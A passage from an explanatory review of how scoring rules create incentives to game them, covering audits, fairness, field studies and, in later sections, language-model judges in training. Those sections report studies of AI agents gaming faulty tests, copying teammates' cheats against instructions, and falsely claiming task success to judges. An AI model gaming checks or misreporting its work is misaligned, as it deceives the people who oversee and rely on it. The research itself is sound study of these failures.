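More auditing can make matters worse, because auditors sometimes accuse honest people. Suppose half of 1,000 applicants are qualified. The other half can fake their way to acceptance for 0.2 but have no honest way to qualify. Auditors catch every fake they check and wrongly flag 10% of the honest applicants they check. As before, getting caught leaves someone 2 worse off than acceptance, so faking is no longer worthwhile once the lender audits 40% of applicants. At that rate, the lender wrongly flags 20 honest people and gets 98% of its decisions right.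 If it audited everyone, it would wrongly flag 50 and get 95% right, without deterring any more faking.

The lender could also audit less and punish more. If the penalty were 10 instead of 2, auditing 8% of applicants would deter the same people. The lender would then wrongly flag 4 honest applicants instead of 20. Their combined loss would still be 40, because each would lose 10 instead of 2. A lender that doesn't bear this loss prefers the harsher penalty, because it saves on audits and makes fewer mistakes. But if losing 10 is much more than five times as bad as losing 2, perhaps because it ruins people, society may be better off with more audits and milder penalties. When harm rises with the square of the penalty, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that the best penalty doesn't depend on how tempting it is to fake, so a planner should respond to greater temptation with more audits.

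To set the audit rate, the designer must know how much people save by faking. A designer who can learn this only from their own audits has to try rates that turn out to be too high or too low, and may have to tolerate some faking. If getting caught hurts some people less than others, deterring everyone with a single audit rate may not be worth the expense.

Like the tax office that promised to audit only honest returns, the lender must keep its promise to audit even when no applicants lie. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti assume that it does and that applicants know the audit rates.

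### Different stakes for different groups

A designer can also strengthen an incentive by raising the stakes, without checking more carefully. In their 2026 paper on fairness, Penn and Patty do this separately for each group, after equalizing the groups' error rates.

Suppose the designer rewards 69% of compliers and 31% of non-compliers in group X, as with the cut at 0.5 in the running example. Scores in group Y are noisier, and the best rates the designer can achieve there are 60% and 40%. The designer can't make Y's scores less noisy, so it makes decisions about X less accurate. If it decides 48% of X's cases by coin toss, X's rates also become 60% and 40%, and the reward gap is 0.2 in both groups.

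In Penn and Patty's first example, the cost of complying averages 0 in group X and 1 in group Y, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. If the stakes are 5 for everyone, complying is worthwhile at costs up to 1, so 84% of X comply but only 50% of Y. If the designer doubles the stakes for Y, compliance there also rises to 84%. The groups then have the same error rates, and a reward is equally strong evidence of compliance in both. Earlier results showed that when groups comply at different rates, no useful but imperfect rule can equalize both the error rates and the strength of that evidence. Penn and Patty avoid this conflict by equalizing the compliance rates.

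However, the same decision now matters twice as much to a member of Y as to a member of X. In both groups, 40% of compliers wrongly miss the reward, but those in X lose 5 and those in Y lose 10. The designer can raise the stakes with a larger benefit for those who pass or a larger fine for those who fail. Both create the same incentive, but the benefit makes members of Y better off and the fine makes them worse off. Group X is also at a disadvantage, because the coin tosses reduce the accuracy of decisions about its members from 69% to 60%.

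Unequal stakes aren't always necessary. If costs in group X varied twice as widely, stakes of 10 for everyone would lead 84% of both groups to comply. This works because the groups' cost distributions cross at a positive cost, here 2. If one group's costs are higher throughout, as in the first example, a smaller share of that group always complies under equal stakes. The designer needs to know each group's cost distribution to tell which case applies.

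American antidiscrimination law distinguishes between treating groups differently and applying one rule that affects them differently. Penn and Patty identify when a designer has to choose between the two, but don't claim that unequal stakes are the right choice. They note that fines scaled to income already attach different consequences to the same decision.

### Promotion and relegation

If gaming takes less effort per point than improving, a single test of the total score can't make improvement worthwhile. Repeated tests can, because skills last longer than faked results. In *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026), agents move up a level if their score is high enough, move down if it is low, and otherwise stay where they are. Higher levels bring larger rewards.

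In one numerical case, a point of improvement costs 0.8 and a point of gaming costs 0.7. The agent keeps 80% of its skill from one round to the next and values a payoff in the next round at 80% of the same payoff now. Improving by one point today therefore saves the agent 0.8 points of improvement in the next round, which is worth 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, today. The net cost of a point of improvement is about 0.29, compared with 0.7 for gaming.

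In general, write c⁺ for the cost of a point of improvement, c⁻ for the cost of a point of gaming, β for the agent's patience and γ for the share of skill that lasts. Improvement never pays, however the designer arranges the levels, if

(1 − βγ) × c⁺ > c⁻.

For example, if improving costs 1.5 and gaming 0.4, the left side is 0.54, and agents always prefer to game.

Even when improvement can be worthwhile, the thresholds have to be the right distance apart. Huang and colleagues assume that each promotion also brings help, such as better teaching. If the next threshold is too low, agents can game their way past it and let the extra help raise their skill. If it is too high, they game or give up. Evenly spaced thresholds can lead agents to any level of skill without gaming, provided that rewards are large enough and gaming takes enough effort. With the patience and retention above, gaming need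 only take about 48% as much effort as improving. Without the extra help, there is a limit to the skill that any series of thresholds can produce, because the most skilled agents forget the most.

The designer needs to know a lot for this remedy to work. In simulations with starting points based on American credit scores, a designer with accurate information used six levels, and nobody gamed. A designer who overestimated by 10% how much skill agents retain set the thresholds too high, so all the agents gamed and the scheme lost 82% of its value. Underestimating retention by 10% reduced the value by only 0.4%, so a designer who isn't sure should lean towards a low estimate.

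The designer provides the rewards at each level, and agents put in the effort to move up and maintain their skills. With only one threshold, agents who start too far below it don't try to reach it, and they lose whatever skill they had.

Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026), in *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers*, find a similar benefit when promotion depends partly on luck. They compare agents who never game with agents who never improve, both looking only one round ahead. If the steps between levels are small enough, the agents who never game do better in the long run. This result fails if gaming takes much less effort than improving or if the rewards are very large.

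Repeated testing is less helpful when people can't improve. *Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) models an employer who tests a worker on probation, where a bad worker can pay to imitate a good one. The employer has to limit how much it tries to learn at any one time to keep manipulation unattractive. If it can't commit to future tests, it either decides correctly after a costly delay or decides immediately and risks a mistake. *Multi-dimensional Test Design* (2025) likewise finds that giving tests one after another can be better or worse than giving them together, depending on whether agents manipulate their results or invest in real ability.

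## How people respond to being scored

The models in earlier sections assume that people notice how a rule affects them and change their behavior when they benefit from doing so. Field studies support this assumption best where people know the rule and can easily change their scores. Several models also imply that a more accurate rule can lead to worse results, but there is less evidence about this.

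### Acting like a high earner in Kenya

Many digital lenders score applicants on their phone use, which applicants can change. One fraudster used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's algorithm, then took $30,000 in a day. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) describes this case and a field experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Participants answered a survey about themselves and installed an app that recorded over 1,000 features of their phone use.

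In the first weeks everyone received a flat payment, so nobody had a reason to change their behavior. The researchers then paid randomly chosen participants for single behaviors. Each extra US cent per text led people to send about 25 more texts a week, while each extra cent per person called during working hours led them to call only 0.5 more people. The estimate for texts is imprecise, but together the results leave little doubt that people responded to the payments.

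In the last stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if their phone use looked like that of a particular kind of person, such as a high earner. The researchers randomly varied whether participants saw the formula. Among those who saw it, 75% of the measured changes in behavior went in the direction the formula rewarded, compared with 39% among those who didn't.

The researchers also randomly varied the formula. The standard formula was the best fit to the weeks without incentives. The robust formula gave less weight to behaviors that people could easily change, and was designed to predict well after people had changed them. The table shows the typical difference between what people were paid and what the researchers would have paid them if they had known their true characteristics, averaged over several targets.

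| | Standard formula | Robust formula |
|---|---|---|
| No incentive | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Incentive, formula hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Incentive, formula disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

The standard formula was more accurate than the robust one on the original data, but less accurate once people knew the formula. Compared with keeping the standard formula hidden, disclosing it raised the error by 23%, while disclosing the robust formula raised it by 9%. The robust formula's advantage under disclosure is statistically clear across all targets together, but not for income alone.

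Much of the improvement came from allowing for differences in how strongly people manipulate their behavior. Participants at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behavior as those at the 10th. Such differences also make scores less informative in Frankel and Kartik's model.

Björkegren and colleagues also simulated a designer repeatedly retraining the standard formula on people's latest behavior. After about four rounds, the formula did almost as well as the robust formula, but then it got worse. For predicting intelligence, it ended up less accurate than before any retraining.

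The experiment is good evidence that ordinary people will game a rule they can see, but it may overstate how quickly they learn to do so. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, says that the researchers held focus groups to find the best ways of changing each behavior and discussed such methods with every participant. Phone use also predicted income poorly, explaining only about 3% of the variation. The labels were fixed, because nobody could become a high earner by making more calls.

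### Poverty scores, published and secret

Governments that can't observe people's incomes often estimate them from housing and possessions, a method called proxy-means testing. Colombia used such a score to decide who could get health insurance and other benefits. Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, found that some local politicians at first timed the household interviews around elections. After the government released the formula to local officials, a sharp break appeared in the distribution of scores, exactly at the cutoff for benefits. The break was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive.

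Households may not have had to do anything, because someone else could lower their scores. Björkegren and colleagues, citing Camacho and Conover, put the value of this manipulation at 7% of the national health and social security budget. Camacho and Conover's study had no randomly chosen comparison group, but honest scoring would be unlikely to produce a break exactly at the eligibility cutoff just after officials learned the formula.

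Björkegren and colleagues cite a 2013 finding by Niehaus and others that adding poverty indicators can make benefits less well targeted when corrupt officials apply the rule, because a more complicated rule makes eligibility harder to verify.

The best evidence against large distortions comes from Indonesia, where the formula is secret. Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2020), in *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests*, worked with the government to change its 2015 census of the poor, which covered 25 million households. They randomized across the country's 34 provinces whether the census asked if the household had a flat-screen television or how many rooms it had. They separately randomized whether it asked about SIM cards or toilets.

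About six months later, a different national survey asked roughly 291,000 households about all four. In provinces where the census had asked about televisions, reported ownership was 1.7 percentage points (about 15%) lower. A year later, the difference had disappeared. The other three questions had no detectable effect.

People had hidden their televisions rather than given them up. A real 15% fall in ownership over six months would have required a 61% drop in sales. Retailers' data show no drop and rule out one larger than about 4%. Records of active SIM cards are less precise but also show no clear effect.

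Banerjee and colleagues estimate that denying owning a television could have raised some households' chance of qualifying by 12 percentage points, a larger gain than for any other item. A television is also easy to hide under a cloth, whereas a census worker can usually see the rooms and the toilet. The effect on reports is less certain than the size of the survey suggests, because without the researchers' control variables it is no longer statistically significant after correcting for testing four questions at once.

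The result applies to secret formulas with many inputs. The government didn't use the new questions in this case, but households couldn't have known that. By contrast, Britain taxed windows as a sign of wealth in the 18th and 19th centuries under a public rule based on that one visible feature, and owners boarded up their windows. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that complicated formulas may be so common partly because they distort behavior less.

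Secrecy therefore protects accuracy in all of these cases. But it would also prevent a rule from encouraging compliance, because people can't respond to a reward gap they don't know about. That isn't a loss when a government uses a fixed label such as poverty, but it would be for a tax office that wants honest returns.

### A better formula for paying insurers

Medicare, the American public health insurance program for older people, provides the clearest test of whether more accurate prediction can fail to help. Patients can choose traditional Medicare, which pays doctors for each service, or a private Medicare Advantage plan, which receives a fixed payment per patient. Until 2004, this payment depended mostly on characteristics such as age and sex, which explained about 1% of the variation in patients' costs. The government then phased in a formula that also used about 70 categories of disease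 and explained 11%.

Brown, Duggan and colleagues (2014), in *How does risk selection respond to risk adjustment?*, use a simple example to show how this could backfire. Suppose there are equal numbers of three kinds of patient:

| Patient | Actual cost | Old payment | New payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Cancer in remission | 6 | 8 | 9.5 |
| Cancer under treatment | 13 | 8 | 9.5 |

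Plans must accept everyone who applies, but they can use advertising and extra benefits to attract particular groups. It costs a plan 1 to attract a healthy patient and 2 to attract a cancer patient in remission. Under the old formula, the plan profits most by attracting healthy patients, and the government overpays by 3 for each. Under the new formula, it profits most by attracting patients in remission, and the government overpays by 3.5 for each.

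The new formula is more accurate across the whole population, reducing the average squared error of the payments from 12.7 to 8.2. But it makes overpayment worse because costs vary more among sick patients than healthy ones, so there is more to gain from picking low-cost patients. The outcome depends on how much costs vary. If the two groups of cancer patients cost 7 and 12 instead of 6 and 13, the overpayment would fall to 2.5.

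To see what plans did, Brown and colleagues used a national survey from 1994 to 2006 that covered more than 55,000 people. They compared patients who moved from traditional Medicare to a private plan with those who stayed, before and after the reform. Patients who moved after the reform had higher risk scores than earlier movers, which closed about a third of the gap with those who stayed. But relative to their scores, they cost over $1,200 a year less than earlier movers had. Overall, private plans still attracted patients who were about as cheap to cover as before.

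Plans could find bargains among patients whom the formula put in the same category. One category combined breast, prostate and colorectal cancer, although breast cancer costs about $1,900 a year less to treat than prostate cancer. After the reform, women in that category became more likely to join private plans, but men did not.

Brown and colleagues found no evidence that the reform reduced overpayments on balance. Private plans didn't report their patients' costs, so the researchers used deaths as a stand-in and estimated that selection added about $317 a year to the overpayment per patient. The government also increased payments to private plans generally at the same time, which makes the effect of the formula harder to isolate. In later studies, Medicare's advisory commission found almost the same degree of selection in 2007 and 2008, whereas McWilliams, Hsu and Newhouse found that it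 had decreased.

Insurers changed which patients they attracted, so the formula worked less well for people in private plans than for the people in traditional Medicare whose data produced it. This didn't require anyone to falsify a score, and patients' health didn't change. Plans may also have gamed the scores, for example by recording "diabetes with complications" where a doctor in traditional Medicare would record only diabetes. Between 2004 and 2006, average risk scores rose by 12% in private plans and 1% in traditional Medicare, but that difference combines such recording with real changes in who enrolled.

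### Résumés written for the machine that reads them

Some employers now use large language models to screen job applications. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) compared how these models judge résumés they generated and equivalent résumés written by people. The models systematically favored their own, even after the researchers controlled for content quality. Larger models did so more strongly, perhaps because they are more sensitive to style that resembles their own.

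If an employer's screening model prefers résumés it wrote itself, applicants have a reason to use the same model. Suppose the screen shortlists 30% of qualified applicants who write their own résumés and 45% of equally qualified applicants who use the model. A few minutes' work then raises an applicant's chances by 15 percentage points. This counts as gaming, although many people would see nothing wrong with it. If the employer raised its standard in response, qualified people who write their own résumés would fail more often, like the honest candidates in the school example.

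The study measured how models treat two kinds of résumé, not what applicants do. It is evidence of an incentive, but applicants would have to discover which kind the models favor before the incentive could influence them.

### Detectors that flag honest writers

Schools and journals use software that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. Here the true label depends on the writer's choice, and compliance means writing without forbidden help. In 2023, Liang and others tested seven detectors on essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The detectors wrongly attributed more than half of these essays to AI, but classified essays by American eighth-graders almost perfectly. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reprints the results.

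This is probably because the detectors respond to predictable wording, which is common both in text from language models and in the writing of people with a limited vocabulary. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's, far fewer essays were flagged as AI-written. Simplifying the word choices in the eighth-graders' essays caused more of them to be flagged.

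For some honest writers, the reward gap was negative. If their school had banned ChatGPT, they would have been more likely to pass the school's detector by using ChatGPT than by obeying the ban. People who had ChatGPT write the whole essay could also escape detection. Detectors caught up to 100% of a set of college admission essays written by ChatGPT, but at most 13% after the researchers told ChatGPT to rewrite them in more literary language.

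Overall accuracy can hide this problem. Suppose 50 of a school's 1,000 students are honest non-native writers, and a detector wrongly flags 30 of them but makes no other mistakes. The detector is 97% accurate, but most of those 50 students are accused of cheating.

These results come from early detectors and an old version of ChatGPT, and the bias may be narrower than they suggest. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) notes that Turnitin, which sells a detector, reported a significant difference between native and non-native writers only for texts under 300 words. It also mentions anecdotal evidence that detectors mistake autistic people's writing for AI. The paper adds that a detector, unlike plagiarism software, can't show the evidence for its verdict, which makes a false accusation hard to refute.

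Detectors can also misjudge other honest writers. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), a review, reports that detectors often misjudge literature reviews, presumably because these are formulaic. It also reports that false positive rates for human-written medical informatics manuscripts reached about 8% for some types of journal.

Comparing groups of writers can't fully separate language from other causes, because the groups may also differ in their subjects and habits. *Style as a Confound* (2026) instead compares original and edited versions of the same academic texts, so the author and content stay the same.

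These detector studies all concern error rates. They show that some honest writers have a reason to change their style or use a language model, but they don't measure how many do.

### Which mechanism each study supports

| Evidence | Label | Response that researchers observed | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone use in Kenya | Fixed | People changed the behaviors that a visible formula rewarded | Gaming |
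| Poverty scores in Colombia | Fixed | Scores clustered just inside the cutoff once officials knew the formula | Gaming, at least partly by officials |
| Census of the poor in Indonesia | Fixed | Some people hid televisions, but sales didn't fall | Misreporting without costly changes |
| Medicare Advantage | Fixed | Insurers attracted patients who were cheap for their scores | Selection |
| Résumé screens | Fixed | Not measured | Unequal treatment of equal applicants |
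| AI-text detectors | Chosen | Not measured | Honest people losing out |

The detectors provide the most direct evidence that honest people lose out, but not that designers raise the cutoff because other people game the rule. They flag honest non-native writers because of how those people write, and would do so even if nobody cheated.

No study here shows a designer maximizing accuracy by deliberately discouraging compliance, and most couldn't have, because their labels were fixed. The detectors come closest to reversing the incentive, but they do so because of a flaw in the score, and nobody has shown that their designers wanted more people to cheat. In Penn's model, the score has no such flaw and the designer foresees the result. The Italian firms that could see their own audit thresholds did choose their labels, but their reported profits rose overall.

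An inexpensive experiment could test the behavioral half of Penn's result. Researchers could assign each participant a cost of complying and compare the negative rule with a rule that rewards nobody. In the running example, 13% of agents comply under the first and 23% under the second. About 260 participants under each rule would give an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. It would be harder to find out whether any organization has adopted a negative rule, because researchers would need to know what the organization was trying to achieve as well as what its rule did.

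## Models judged by other models

People have to notice a rule before it can change what they do, but a language model doesn't have to if its developers train it on the rule's verdicts. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers now use language models' judgments to compare systems, filter training data and compute training rewards. When the judgments serve as rewards, any difference in how the judge treats honest work and gaming affects what the model being trained learns to do.

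### How a judge's score becomes an incentive

In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers to a task, a judge scores them, and an update makes the answers that scored above average more likely. The judge may be another language model or a program that runs tests.

Suppose a coding model solves a task honestly 80% of the time and games the tests 20% of the time. The judge passes 70% of the honest answers and 40% of the gamed ones, and a pass earns a reward of 1. The average reward is 0.64. Honest answers average 0.06 more and gamed answers 0.24 less, so the update makes honest answers more likely. The model doesn't have to weigh its options for this to happen. The direction of the change still depends on the reward gap Δ, which is 0.3 here.

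In the simplest form of this training, the log-odds of an honest answer rise at a rate proportional to

q(1 − q)Δ,

where q is the share of answers that are honest. In the example, this is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.048. If only 1% of the answers were honest, it would be about 0.003, and if none were, it would be zero.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that if the judge errs at random, training improves a model when the gap is positive and makes it worse when the gap is negative. They found the same pattern when they trained a small model to write Python with deliberately corrupted rewards. In their theory, errors that leave the gap positive slow training but don't change where it ends.

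### Where the comparison breaks down

Agents in Penn's model incur a private cost when they comply, so only some of them comply if the reward gap is small. Rad and colleagues' theory has no such cost, and any positive gap eventually makes nearly every answer correct.

The nearest equivalent to a cost is a penalty that developers often apply for moving away from the starting model. Under a standard formula for the best trained model, the odds of an honest answer are the starting odds multiplied by e^(Δ/β), where Δ is the gap and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose 20% of the answers are honest at first and β is 0.1. A gap of 0.3 then raises the honest share to 83%, but a gap of 0.05 raises it only to 29%. The size of the gap therefore matters again, though because of a setting that the developers chose.

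A second difference is that training can reward only what the model does. Rad and colleagues note that it can't teach a correct approach the model never tries. Likewise, a serious flaw in the judge does no harm until an answer happens to exploit it, after which training makes such answers more common.

A judge's error rate can change a lot during training. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models to add and subtract decimals, using judges with known flaws. One judge accepted nearly right answers as well as right ones. By about the fiftieth training step, it was accepting almost all of the models' wrong answers, and the models stopped improving well short of what they could have learned.

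Another judge accepted any answer that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the models added it to mostly sound arithmetic, and their accuracy leveled off. When the word was "python", they learned to write code-like text with an arbitrary number at the end, and accuracy fell almost to zero. The judge's error rate before training did not predict which outcome would follow. Developers have to measure the gap on the model's answers throughout training to know the incentive.

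An agent in the economic models decides each case separately, whereas training on one task can change a trained model's behavior on others. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) studied this with a tiny model that learned 64 multiplication problems. For each problem, the judge accepted the right answer and one wrong one. When every problem had a different accepted wrong answer, wrong answers fell from about 13% of rewarded answers to 2.5%. When all 64 problems had the same one, wrong answers ended at 16% of rewarded answers on average, and the model's true accuracy was 84% instead of 97%.

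The judge made the same number of kinds of error in both cases. But a wrong answer rewarded on only one problem gets no reward on the other 63, and training on those makes it less likely on every problem. This effect disappeared when Li and colleagues gave each problem its own parameters. Whether wrong answers ended up more common than at the start depended on the size of the training steps. Results for the widely accepted answer varied a lot between runs, but the comparison between the two cases was more stable.

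### Grading that punishes "I don't know"

A grader that makes no mistakes can still reward the wrong behavior. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) consider tests that give 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". If a model has a chance p of being right, guessing scores p points on average and abstaining scores zero, so guessing is better whenever the model has any chance of being right.

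If compliance means admitting uncertainty, the reward gap is −p. The grader marks every answer correctly, but it measures only whether the answer is right. Developers want to encourage honesty about not knowing.

Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a level of confidence stated in the instructions. Answering then earns, on average,

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

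The expected score for answering is positive if p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t, so a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above t. If t is 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The article gives this penalty as 2, which would correspond to a t of two thirds.) With the 3-point penalty, a model that is 80% likely to be right gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 60% likely to be right loses 0.6.

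Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Both know the answers to 60, and a guess at any of the others has a 10% chance of being right.

| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Right-or-wrong score | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses when unsure | 64 | 36 | 0 | 64 | −44 |
| Admits uncertainty | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |

The model that makes 36 false statements gets the higher score under right-or-wrong grading. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded this way and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth gave partial credit, but might still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains errors. They want developers to change the main benchmarks, because adding a few separate tests for false statements would leave most of the incentive to guess in place.

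Grading explains only why such errors persist. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a model can be expected to make some errors after learning from a large body of text, even if all of it is true. A penalty can help only if the model can distinguish questions it usually gets right from those it usually gets wrong.

Developers can instead reward abstention directly. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0 and "I don't know" earns a, answering is worthwhile only when the probability p of being correct is above a. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested rewards for abstaining during training. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

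### When a more accurate judge teaches less

Many judges give each answer a number instead of a pass or a fail. Developers usually test such a judge, called a reward model, by showing it pairs of answers and counting how often it scores the better one higher. This kind of accuracy differs from the share of cases classified correctly, but it has a similar weakness because it ignores how far apart the scores are.

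Suppose a reward model that scores from 0 to 1 gives gibberish 0, a poor answer 0.97, a fair answer 0.98 and a good answer 0.99. It ranks all four correctly, but a model that never writes gibberish can raise its score by only 0.02 by going from poor answers to good ones. A reward model that gave the poor answer 0.3, the fair answer 0.2 and the good answer 0.9 would rank one pair wrongly but give a much stronger incentive to write good answers.

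*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training is slow whenever a reward model gives similar scores to the answers that the language model is likely to produce, no matter how accurately it ranks them. Different language models produce different answers, so the reward model that works best for one may not work best for another.

They confirmed this in experiments with a language model of 2.8 billion parameters, using an established reward model as a stand-in for true quality. To make a reward model that was perfectly accurate but unhelpful for training, they shrank the differences between the established model's scores and kept the ranking. Training with this version improved true quality more slowly than training with reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of the language model's own answers correctly. In the first rounds of training,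 some of the inaccurate reward models even worked better than the established one.

| | Correlation with the gain in true quality after one round |
|---|---|
| Spread of scores on the model's own answers | 0.83 |
| Ranking accuracy on the model's own answers | −0.28 |
| Average of spread and accuracy | 0.94 |

These correlations come from a few reward models, one of which the researchers designed to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy is generally harmful. In longer training, true quality stops improving sooner with an inaccurate reward model, and may fall as the language model learns to exploit the reward model's errors.

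A more accurate judge can also be easier to game. Egashira and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Huang and others compared language models with hand-written rules for checking answers to math problems. The language models were more accurate on a fixed set of answers, but they were easier to exploit, and models trained with them turned out worse. The fixed set measured errors on answers that nobody had yet adapted to the judges.

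### Judges that pass failed work

Developers increasingly use language models as agents, which take many steps on a user's behalf, and use other language models to judge whether the agents succeeded. You et al. point out that a judge that reads only the record of a run may miss decisive facts, such as whether a file or database actually changed.

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) measured what such judges can detect, using a simulated customer service desk. He took correct runs and inserted one fault into each, such as issuing a refund without checking whether the customer was eligible. He then compared how often a judge flagged the faulty runs with how often it flagged the matching correct ones. If a flagged run earns no reward, the difference is the reward gap. The test set contained 300 faulty runs and 100 correct ones.

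| Judge | Faulty runs flagged | Correct runs flagged | Accuracy | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, told to check each step | 99% | 100% | 74% | −0.01 |
| Larger model, sees only the request and final reply | 61% | 33% | 63% | 0.16 |
| Larger model, told to check each step | 86% | 0% | 89% | 0.83 |

The small model is more accurate than the larger one that reads only the reply, but it flags almost everything, so training an agent on its verdicts would not teach the agent to avoid faults. The small model is similar to the rule in the running example that rewards nobody.

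Four of the six kinds of fault left the final reply unchanged, so the judge that read only the reply saw no evidence of them. It flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with these faults, depending on the fault, but it flagged the matching correct runs equally often.

Even the best judge did poorly on one fault, an invented promise to the customer at the end of a run. The gap for that fault was only 0.18. The judge reliably caught one of the four promises that Mohammadi used but almost never caught the other three. These figures come from two models and one simulated setting.

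Agents' own reports can mislead judges further. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 runs in which agents from eight model families handled customer requests. Of the 1,730 runs that failed, the agent claimed success in 616 and admitted that it had not finished in 753. The rest were unclear.

Advani asked five language models, each with five different prompts, whether the agents had completed their tasks. He then compared runs where the agent falsely claimed success with runs where it admitted failure. When one run of each kind was paired at random, the judge rated the false claim as the more likely failure only 18% to 30% of the time, so the honest agent got the worse score in most pairs.

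This is the closest any of these judges comes to a reversed incentive. Suppose a judge passes 40% of false claims and 5% of honest admissions. For an agent that has already failed, the gap in pass rates between admitting the failure and hiding it is −0.35, so training on the judge's verdicts would make false claims more common. Advani didn't train any agents, so this is an inference from the scores. An agent that could complete the task would have a separate incentive to do so.

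A perfect judge would remove the reversal but still wouldn't reward honesty, because both runs failed and both would score zero. The judge assesses whether the task got done, so an agent gets no credit for admitting that it failed, just as it gets none for saying "I don't know".

A judge's overall agreement with true outcomes can hide how often it passes failed runs. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, automatically rewrote a judge's instructions using runs whose true outcomes they knew. The new judge passed 11.5% of failed runs, compared with 17.3% for a generic judge, but its overall agreement with the outcomes was not significantly better. The reduction amounts to three runs, so the result is a stronger argument for developers to report this error separately than it is evidence that the method works.

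### Cheating that spreads between agents

An agent can also start cheating without any training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code would always fail it. Vaid instructed the agents not to work around the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. Across 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, Vaid kept the models' weights fixed and measured how often agents cheated to pass the faulty test.

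Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Expected reward explains part of this. Agents can see from the record how the automatic check treats each kind of conduct, and in these tasks the check accepted cheats and rejected honest code. Even when six honest teammates had failed and nobody had cheated, 14% of agents cheated, compared with none when the record was empty.

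But agents also copied cheats that brought no reward. In one experiment, the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the cheat had been penalized. This reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. In another, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated anyway. This might be partly because an agent that expects rejection whatever it does has nothing to lose by cheating, but that can't explain why most agents copied a cheat that had led to a penalty.

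Vaid suggests two explanations. Agents may treat an acceptance as permission, and they often cited it as their reason. They can also learn a method from the record, which contains code that passes the faulty test and keeps it visible even after a rejection. The second explanation matches the role of exploration in training. An incentive to cheat has little effect until agents find a way to do it, and in a team only one of them has to find it.

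Other results have little to do with reward. When the record carried no labels, 54 of 84 agents cheated, but only 18 of 84 did after a teammate posted a message naming the faulty test and the rule. The message did not change what the check would accept. It was much less effective once the check had accepted the cheat, and 82% of agents still cheated after the message in that case.

Cheating sometimes carried over to a new problem. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem with an empty record in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. The difference mostly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first one's notes. In a separate experiment with networks of 256 agents, none cheated on the second problem.

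Results also differed greatly between models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Most experiments used a single OpenAI model, and every task was a programming task with one bad test, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. Still, a theory based only on expected reward would overestimate how much protection a good reviewer provides. Vaid proposes testing whether removing rejected cheats from the shared record stops cheating from spreading.

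### Rewarding honest reports separately

Training a model against a lie detector or another monitor can teach it to be honest or to evade the monitor. Another approach is to reward the model for honesty even when it has done something wrong.

In December 2025, OpenAI described a method of this kind called confessions. After answering, the model writes a separate report on whether it followed its instructions. A judge rewards the report only for honesty, and nothing in the report affects the reward for the answer.

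Suppose a model earns a reward of 1 by gaming a task, and another 1 if a judge accepts its report on whether it gamed the task. The judge accepts 90% of honest admissions and 60% of false denials. Admitting the gaming then earns 1.9 on average and denying it earns 1.6, so honesty can be the better choice even when the judge is quite unreliable. If the model lost the first reward by admitting the gaming, it would earn an average of 0.9 for admitting it and 1.6 for denying it.

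This method lets developers detect gaming that the model can recognize, but it doesn't make gaming less rewarding. Developers also have to commit to keeping the two rewards separate. If they lowered the reward for an answer because the model had confessed to gaming, the model would again have an incentive to deny it.

The same separation could help with the agents in Advani's study. A judge could give one reward for completing the task and a separate reward for accurately stating whether the agent completed it.

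### Could a judge learn to reward gaming?

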